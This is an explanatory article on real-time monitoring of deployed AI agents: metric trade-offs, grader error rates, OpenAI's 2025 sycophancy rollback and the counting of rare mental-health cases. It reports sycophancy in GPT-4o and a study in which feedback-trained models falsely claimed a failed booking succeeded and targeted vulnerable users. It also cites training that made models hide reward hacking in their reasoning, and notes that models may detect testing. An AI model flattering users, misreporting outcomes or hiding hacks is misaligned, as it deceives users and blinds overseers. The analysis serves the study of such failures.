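# Monitoring deployed AI agents in real time: metrics for fairness, safety and user satisfaction, and the trade-offs between them

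## What it means to monitor a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal with limited human direction. It might message a customer, call a software tool or turn a steering wheel. Monitoring a deployed agent means measuring it repeatedly on its production traffic, which consists of the requests that real people send and the actions the agent takes. Operators do this to learn whether the agent causes harm, treats people fairly and gives users what they came for, ideally soon enough to act on what they learn.

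Before release, developers rely mostly on offline evaluation, which means running the agent on a fixed set of test cases outside live use. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a team can run these tests on every code change, and no user is harmed if the agent fails. But the test cases are based on guesses about what users will do, and bad guesses produce false confidence. Agents also vary from run to run. One that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), so a single pass in testing is weak evidence of reliable service. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that some models can detect that they are being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests.

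Monitoring avoids the guesswork because the requests are real, but it is reactive. A problem reaches users before the operator knows about it. The detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and its discovery. Live requests also come without correct answers. Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome against which one checks a metric. Anthropic says that production monitoring supplies ground truth about how agents perform, but also that it lacks ground truth for grading. Both points are fair, because a live system produces plenty of real outcomes but the operator often can't see them.

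The A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a system on real users, falls between the two methods. It is the cleanest way to learn whether a change made things better or worse, but it takes days or weeks to give a clear result and covers only the changes a team chose to try.

### One run, from request to reaction

Monitoring relies on logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes the conventions for agents in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. Under these conventions, each model call and each tool call becomes a "span", one timed step in the trace of a run. Logs can include the prompts and responses, the arguments the agent passed to a tool and the results that came back, according to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026).

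*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which a customer asks for a refund. At 10:21:03.112 a planning component splits the request into a policy check, a call to the refund tool and a verification. A third of a second later the policy component reports that the customer is eligible, the product was defective and the amount is 1,299. Three milliseconds after that, a warning appears in the log because the next step requires a field named "refund reason code" and the policy component has supplied one named "reason". At 10:21:03.782 the refund tool rejects the call because the field is missing. The verifier, which is meant to confirm the refund's final status, then fails too. The fault lies two steps before the verifier, in a change to the format of the policy component's output.

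The last thing to monitor is the customer's reaction, which those log lines don't contain. The customer may click a thumbs-down, write again, phone the company or give up. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching every user report to the logged run behind it, so that engineers can start from the agent's steps as well as the complaint.

This failure produced an error code, but others leave no errors in the log. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no new one, yet every tool call returns success. An expenses agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, also without an error. An agent's closing message is no more reliable than the log. A booking agent can say that it has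 booked a flight, but the outcome, as Anthropic puts it, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A small experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much an operator can miss by checking only the end of a run. They built 32 tasks resembling ordinary online services, ran each three times, and planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs, such as picking the wrong order to update. Each wrong update left a permanent mark in an audit record. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided any unsafe operation. When the agent could repair its work after a failed final check, correct endings rose to 99%. Safe runs stayed at 50%, because the repair could not erase the unsafe operations the agent had already performed. Only a monitor that watched the steps and interrupted the agent midway raised the safe share, to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 mistakes without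 a false alarm, but the researchers had planted those mistakes themselves, so nobody should expect the same score on real traffic. The gap between 99% correct endings and 50% safe runs does not depend on that score.

### Safety, satisfaction and fairness

Safety metrics count bad events. A harm rate is the share of conversations, actions or miles driven in which the agent hurts someone or damages something. Another metric counts unauthorised actions, such as paying a refund above the agent's limit or deleting a file without permission.

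Satisfaction metrics are meant to measure whether users got what they wanted. The common ones are ratings (thumbs up or down, or stars), task completion, and return visits, which are used on the assumption that people come back to a service that helped them. These metrics can conflict, since a user may also come back because the first visit didn't solve their problem.

Fairness metrics compare groups of people, and the difference between two groups on any metric is a group gap. For the refund agent there are three natural comparisons:

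- Equal shares: does the agent approve the same fraction of requests from each group?
- Equal error rates: among customers who were entitled to a refund, does the agent wrongly refuse the same fraction in each group? (And the same for wrongful approvals among those who were not entitled.)
- Same answer when only the group changes: if the operator resubmits an identical request with a different name on it, does the decision stay the same?

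An agent can pass one of these fairness tests and fail another, and in some circumstances it cannot pass them all. The tests also need quite different data, as do the safety and satisfaction metrics.

| Metric | Data it needs | When the data arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | A sample of cases with a verdict on each; for injuries and losses, reports from outside | Minutes to days for verdicts; weeks, or never, for outside reports |
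| Unauthorised actions | The log of tool calls and a list of what the agent may do | Within seconds, if the list covers the action |
| Ratings | Users' clicks | Within minutes, from the few who click |
| Task completion | The final state of the database, or a verdict on the conversation | At the end of the run, or later if the customer reopens the case |
| Return visits | A record of who came back | Days to weeks |
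| Equal shares | Decisions, plus each person's group | With the decision, where the group is known |
| Equal error rates | The same, plus the correct decision | Whenever ground truth arrives, if it does |
| Same answer | Pairs of requests that differ only in the group | On demand, since the operator writes the pairs |

Metrics that are available quickly have problems too. According to Anthropic, user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Fairness is hard to measure because many operators don't know which group a user belongs to and have good privacy reasons for not asking. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors' offices, because the stakes depend on the user. How to find this out without collecting identifying information remained unresolved.

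No single metric covers everything, so teams that try to improve one usually set limits on others. A metric that must stay within its limit, whatever else improves, is called a guardrail metric. For example, a team that wants the refund agent to complete more tasks might require that wrongful payments stay below 1%, because the easiest way to complete every task would be to approve every refund.

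### How far a number can be trusted

A metric is valid to the extent that it tracks what it is named for. A "satisfaction score" built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has little validity if the ratings mostly reflect how much the agent flatters users. Nearly every live metric is a proxy for something the operator cannot observe directly or in time. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) attribute this reliance on proxies to ground truth that arrives late or never. Sometimes the operator's own response makes the ground truth unavailable. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

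Drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, users or behaviour, illustrates the gap between a proxy and its target. Software can detect a change in inputs without any ground truth, but that doesn't show whether the agent's answers are correct. The agent may handle the yearly surge in refund requests after Christmas perfectly well, and it may give wrong answers even when the requests look the same as before. Naveed and colleagues found many tools that watch for shifts in inputs and outputs, but only two sources that monitored whether the relationship between an input and its correct answer had changed. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised a similar concern about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. They also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a target.

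Measuring anything that depends on the meaning of a conversation requires reading it. When there are thousands of conversations a day, the reader is increasingly a model grader, a language model prompted to score or classify another system's outputs. Graders also make mistakes, and four terms describe them. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 100 real failures, and a grader sorts the conversations as follows.

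| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Grader does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 10%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the grader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A grader with fairly high sensitivity and specificity can therefore still produce more false alarms than true ones, and the false share grows as the event gets rarer. A dashboard that reports the flagged share as the failure rate would show 17% when it is actually 10%.

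The distortion also affects trends, which is arguably worse, because trends are what operators watch. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use a single figure for this, the net detection rate, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the table it is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The flagged share that one should expect is then

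flagged share = false-alarm rate + net detection rate × base rate

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. That gives 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.17, as in the table. Now let engineers halve the real failure rate, from 10% to 5%. The flagged share falls from 17% to 13.5%, a drop of 3.5 points where the real drop was 5. If the net detection rate were zero, the number on the dashboard would not respond to real changes at all.

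At Meta, where Luo and Gao work on agents that answer customers on behalf of merchants, a set of model graders had been in service for over a year before anyone checked it on live traffic against independently reviewed human labels. For failures caused by the agent's own ability, rather than by gaps in the information the merchant had supplied, the net detection rate was −0.022, no better than chance. The measurements of individual components had all looked acceptable, and the people reviewing alongside the graders had been compensating for what the graders missed. In later audits, the rate rose to 0.22, then 0.33, then 0.550.

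These results come from one company and have no confidence intervals. The guidelines, graders and reviewers all changed along the way, so nobody can say which change produced the improvement. The first reading is more useful, because one case is enough to show that a grader can run for a year and provide almost no information about the failure it is meant to detect.

Human judgment is also imperfect. Luo and Gao compared ways of judging whether an agent had completed its task. People working alone had a precision of 51% and a sensitivity of 73%, while the grader alone had 67% and 54%. A combined workflow, in which a second reviewer settled disagreements, did better than either on both measures, with a precision of 71% and a sensitivity of 77%. Much of what is treated as ground truth in monitoring is careful human opinion, and the experts at Meta revised theirs too.

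### What practitioners know, and how well they know it

Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, AI 800-4, in March 2026. They began with 23 papers and a draft set of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small workshops for invited experts inside and outside the federal government, and a larger one included model developers, companies that deploy AI, outside evaluators and academics. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

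The result is six categories of monitoring. Functionality covers whether the system still works as intended, and operations covers whether the service stays up. Human factors covers the quality and transparency of what people experience. Security covers attacks and misuse, compliance covers laws and rules, and large-scale impacts covers whether the system "promotes human flourishing". The three families of metric do not match these categories one to one. Satisfaction falls mostly under human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature. The NIST team reads this difference as a possible sign of neglect. Safety is spread over several categories. Fairness has no category of its own, and the workshop question about whether some groups suffer more adverse events than others is under large-scale impacts.

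The most basic problem is deciding what to measure. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one of Rao and colleagues' participants said, and the same complaint appears in several of the papers. Another participant didn't know what the plan was once an anomaly was found. Rao and colleagues worked from notes and don't report how many people shared these views, so they should be read as a recurring worry among practitioners, not as a survey result.

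*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of 86 practitioners, found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes teams that want automated, scalable evaluation but for now rely on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert judgment.

There is little evidence on whether the available monitoring tools work. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in production: 37 academic publications and 57 items of gray literature, mostly the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled evaluation, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

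The headline split is a little unfair to researchers because 39 of the 94 sources are vendor product pages, which were never likely to contain an experiment. Eight of the 24 academic publications that present an approach evaluated it live, compared with one of the 54 gray sources. Unfortunately, nearly all the material on today's agents comes from gray sources. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents built on language models, 46 are gray and 33 are tool websites. One vendor reports having monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which is decent evidence of demand for the product but doesn't show how many problems it caught or missed.

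Some of these products may work very well, but without evaluations, evidence of how monitoring performs on real agents comes mainly from companies' accounts of their own systems, along with what courts, regulators and outside researchers have managed to obtain. This evidence can show that a particular metric missed a particular problem. It is much weaker on how often that happens, because companies choose which episodes to write up and cannot report problems their monitoring missed entirely.

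## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: when user ratings outweighed other signals

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear whether or not it was true or good for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI treats this behaviour as a possible safety problem as well as an annoyance.

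This case is simpler than most involving agents, since the only actions at issue were chat messages. It is useful because OpenAI described its launch decision in some detail, including the evidence it overrode.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the next two days staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model's behaviour fell short. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This change was quick because it needed no retraining, and OpenAI hoped it would remove much of the harm while engineers prepared a better fix. On Monday 28 April they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

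The detection delay was therefore about three days, and the whole episode lasted about five. That is quick for a fault that produces no error codes, but less comforting at ChatGPT's scale. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, puts the number of weekly users at 500 million. Neither statement gives the number of conversations affected or identifies the signal that was decisive on Sunday.

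### The same thumbs, used twice

ChatGPT users can give any answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings at two separate points.

The first was training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations), and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened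 the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI hedged this diagnosis and published no numbers with it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It is also unclear how new the signal was. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement describes these ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models.

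The second use was in deciding whether to launch a model. Once a candidate model has passed the earlier checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The A/B test was one of four kinds of evidence OpenAI had before the April launch.

| Check | What it covered | What it showed in April |
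|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no warning; no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some found the behaviour slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |

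OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of its launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the testers' unease, which nobody could quantify. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That seems right about this launch, but it is harder to turn into a rule. Experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that had happened before.

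### Why the A/B test could not catch it

A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Take users who ask about a quarrel in which they were at fault. Suppose a candid answer gets a thumbs-up from 60% of the people who rate it and a flattering answer gets one from 75%. The old model flatters in 20% of these conversations, so its approval rate is

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 60% = 63%

Training on the thumbs rewards flattery, and the flattering share rises to 80%. Approval becomes

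0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%

The A/B test correctly finds that users rate the new model nine points higher, but the share of candid answers has dropped from 80% to 20%. Running the test on more users would make the nine-point estimate more certain without revealing this drop.

User ratings in the A/B test can still show whether training failed to carry over to new conversations or broke some other feature that people care about. They can't show whether approval was the right target, because the training signal and the test share the same error. A second measurement is an independent check only to the extent that it goes wrong in different cases from the first. OpenAI's other A/B metrics, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, don't help much here because they also record what people like at the time.

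Removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training wouldn't fully solve this, because a company that tests many versions and ships the ones with the best ratings is also optimising for ratings, just more slowly. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since May 2024, and each one often combined many small adjustments that the company had tested separately. If ratings influenced which adjustments OpenAI kept, they would have pushed the model towards whatever earns a thumbs-up, even without being used as a reward signal in training.

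### Do people rate flattery higher?

Good experimental evidence now supports the example's assumption that they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm or machine-like tone, and the second varied whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI.

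The third experiment was closer to real use. In it, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), both chatbots were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

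Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
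| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The first two rows resemble the ratings and return visits that an operator would normally monitor, and both improved in every experiment. In the live chat, the flattering chatbot scored 9% higher on quality and 13% higher on likelihood of reuse. The last two rows show the harm, which no chatbot has a button to record. People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the dispute after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

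Two further results suggest that users may not spot the problem themselves. Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much. They also often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest", so asking for written comments might not have exposed the problem either.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared flattery with disapproval, and a chatbot instructed to find your behaviour morally unacceptable is unpleasant to consult. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The rating gap between flattery and tactful candour could well be smaller than the table suggests. Each experiment also covered only one conversation and mostly measured what people intended to do. Still, the two effects an operator needs to know about, better ratings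 and worse judgment, appeared together all three times.

The same article contains a possible version of the metric that OpenAI lacked. The researchers gave 11 models a range of questions and computed an action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action ÷ (answers that affirm it + answers that reject it)

The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average across 2,000 forum posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April update. So sycophancy was common before OpenAI made it worse, and restoring an earlier version probably did not remove it.

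The metric has limits as a monitoring tool. A model grades the answers to open-ended questions, and it was reliable only at separating clear approval from clear rejection. The headline figures leave out the answers in between, which make up most of the data. For general advice questions, the median model had 885 usable answers out of 3,027. But the metric uses a fixed set of questions and doesn't depend on what users like, and an independent check in April needed both qualities.

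### Training on ratings, in simulation and at Meta

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned about this before the update, in their November 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool call and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Developers have an extra reason to distrust ratings of agents that act through tools, because users often give a rating before they know the outcome.

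In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A metric averaged over all users can therefore look healthy while a small group receives nearly all the harm.

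The attempted fixes were also disappointing. Mixing in safety training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations worked better. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model being trained began to talk users out of booking instead.

The obvious weakness of that work was its use of simulated users. OpenAI's episode, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and a live trial at Meta have since provided evidence from real people. None of this evidence tests the most worrying finding, the targeting of a vulnerable minority.

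*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Meta trial. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

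In a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. If the starting rate was about one heart per thousand messages, the larger gain is roughly 0.3 extra hearts per thousand. The training that produced this gain made the chatbot's responses more positive and bubbly in general. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model added sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

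Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell. Helpfulness fell more at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both weights. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved the gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with these results, although the lower-weight version lost only a little helpfulness. The drops are stronger evidence of a conflict because training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. Part of the conflict with safety is understandable, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request, even when refusing was correct.

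Signals other than ratings can have the same problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small experimental run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut) became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so its reasoning became a less reliable guide to what it was doing.

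In all these cases the metric was informative until someone optimised it, as Goodhart's law would predict. Among ordinary responses, a heart or a thumbs-up tends to go with a better answer. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and if flattery or silence is easier to produce than a better answer, the score becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

### What OpenAI changed, and what ratings are still good for

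After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy or a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. This rule works somewhat like a guardrail metric without a published limit. OpenAI also planned to add an early test phase for volunteers, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations in release notes.

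The sycophancy tests address the April failure most directly. They will remain an independent check only as long as OpenAI doesn't train against them, and the company will be tempted to, because they offer a convenient way to train the model to be less sycophantic.

OpenAI's first statement also proposed a fix that looks weaker. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. Counting return visits may introduce the same bias, because participants in the flattery experiments also said they were more likely to come back. Surveys months later would be better, though slower, but they would still miss harms that users don't recognise. The same problem arises with conversations that reduce people's autonomy.

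Ratings are still useful. They cost almost nothing to collect, arrive within minutes, and come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues point out that the usual alternative, paid annotators who follow written guidelines, may not share ordinary users' priorities. Ratings also carry some information about later behaviour. At Meta, when the thumbs-down share of a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still using the chatbot in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, and people who keep using a chatbot are not necessarily better off for it.

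Among user ratings, the thumbs-down has the strongest case for use as a signal. OpenAI observes that it "usually means something went wrong"; in other words, it has high precision. Its sensitivity is surely much lower, since few people click and a flattered user has no reason to complain. Thumbs-downs are therefore useful for choosing conversations to read and detecting sudden breakage, but not as a score to minimise. If they become rarer after an update, the model may have fixed real faults or stopped telling people things they dislike, and someone has to read a sample of the conversations to find out which.

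## Counting rare mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT traffic

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The New York Times reported this in an investigation that Khaleej Times also published, as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. User ratings could not replace the missing search, and they had also failed to expose ChatGPT's sycophancy in April.

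In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often three kinds of mental-health concerns appeared in production traffic.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
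| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put the user base at more than 800 million a week, so these small shares amount to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The two suicide rates also use different definitions, since only the message rate includes implicit signs.

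OpenAI did not update the rates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, or in its May announcement on sensitive conversations. The user base has since passed one billion a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the old rates still held, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This figure is a guess, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed.

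These counts depend heavily on definitions. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found reports that put the share of AI users who seek mental health support from it between 3% and 70%. Their own approximation is 27%, and they attribute the spread partly to the lack of standard categories. OpenAI's categories are much narrower, which helps, but "possible signs" in a chat are much weaker evidence than a diagnosis.

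### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania is 0.07%, so that a million users include 700 real cases. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them. Even with 99.9% specificity, it also flags 0.1% of the 999,300 other users, or about 999 people. Most of the flags are therefore false, and the dashboard shows a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true rate. Small changes in specificity greatly change this measured rate.

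| Specificity | Real cases flagged | Other users flagged | Precision | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% | 0.16% |
| 99.8% | 630 | 1,999 | 24% | 0.26% |

An update that lowered the detector's specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% would therefore raise the measured rate of psychosis by 60%, even if the actual rate among users stayed the same.

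An operator that knows the detector's error rates can undo the distortion by turning round the earlier formula for the flagged share:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.07%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening.

The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model labelled 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs as showing evidence of substance misuse. After the researchers used human reviews to adjust for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0% (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

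For an event as rare as psychosis in chat traffic, however, a small error in the estimate of specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. With the same flagged rate of 0.163%, the corrected rate becomes 0.13% if specificity is 99.95% instead of 99.9%. At 99.85% it becomes 0.01%, and at 99.8% it is negative, which is impossible. An operator therefore has to know specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check roughly 15,000 harmless cases.

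Published classifiers for this kind of text fall well short of that standard. epocrates reports on one that detected mental-health conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On 370 conversations labelled by people, it had 87% sensitivity, 95% specificity and 67% precision, which implies that about a tenth of the conversations were about mental health. At a prevalence of 0.07%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 1%.

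The correction also fails completely when the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model graders checking live transaction agents, includes a batch in which the grader flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The paper notes that reweighting zero flags cannot recover the missing cases.

A detector accurate enough for counting messages may not be accurate enough for counting users, because each user sends many messages and any of them could be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a user sends 50 messages a week, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag that week is about 0.5%. That is seven times the 0.07% the operator is trying to measure. False flags probably cluster on particular people, such as crime novelists, which would lower the figure.

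OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But it doesn't publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether the 0.07% is a raw count or a corrected one. Suppose it is a raw count. If the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the true rate is about 0.02%. If the detector raises no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true rate is 0.14%, more than six times as high. Both sets of assumptions seem fairly reasonable.

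### Choosing which conversations to read

People have to read conversations to measure the detector's error rates, and most conversations contain nothing of interest. Reading the flagged ones is efficient and gives the detector's precision, but finding the cases it missed takes much more reading. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the 70 missed cases are spread among 998,000 unflagged users, or about one in 14,000. A reviewer who read the chats of 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged users would have about an even chance of finding no missed cases.

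A better method is to sample unevenly and weight the results to correct for this. Suppose 700 of 1,000,000 users are real cases, and a quick-to-compute risk score flags 10,000 users, including 500 of the real cases. The staff have time to review 2,000 users. If they choose them at random from all users, they will find one or two real cases. If they choose 1,000 from the flagged group and 1,000 from the rest, they will find about 50 in the flagged group. To estimate the total, they count each of those cases as 10 users, because they reviewed a tenth of that group, and any case found among the rest as 990.

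On average this gives the right answer of 700, but any single sample can be well off. About four times in five, the low-risk sample will contain no real case and the estimate will come out near 500. When it contains one, the estimate jumps to nearly 1,500. An operator that sees its weekly rate triple should check whether one reviewed conversation caused the change.

Pinterest has run a more refined version of this every day for over a year to measure the share of views that go to rule-breaking content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A model labels the selected items, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its probability of selection. The risk score affects only which items get picked, so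 a less accurate score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

This raised the share of real violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, very aggressive weighting made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did, because a few unlikely picks dominated the result.

Pinterest also sends a random subset of each sample to human reviewers, chosen with the same weights, so that the grader's error rates apply to the content it labels. When the measured rate jumps, staff rerun the labels and have experts look at the most influential items before they accept that anything has changed. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, the system can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Its results correlate only weakly with user reports, which is a fairly good reason not to rely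 on them. Private conversations would be harder to measure because they are longer than a pin, their meaning often depends on what came before, and there are good reasons to limit how many of them strangers read.

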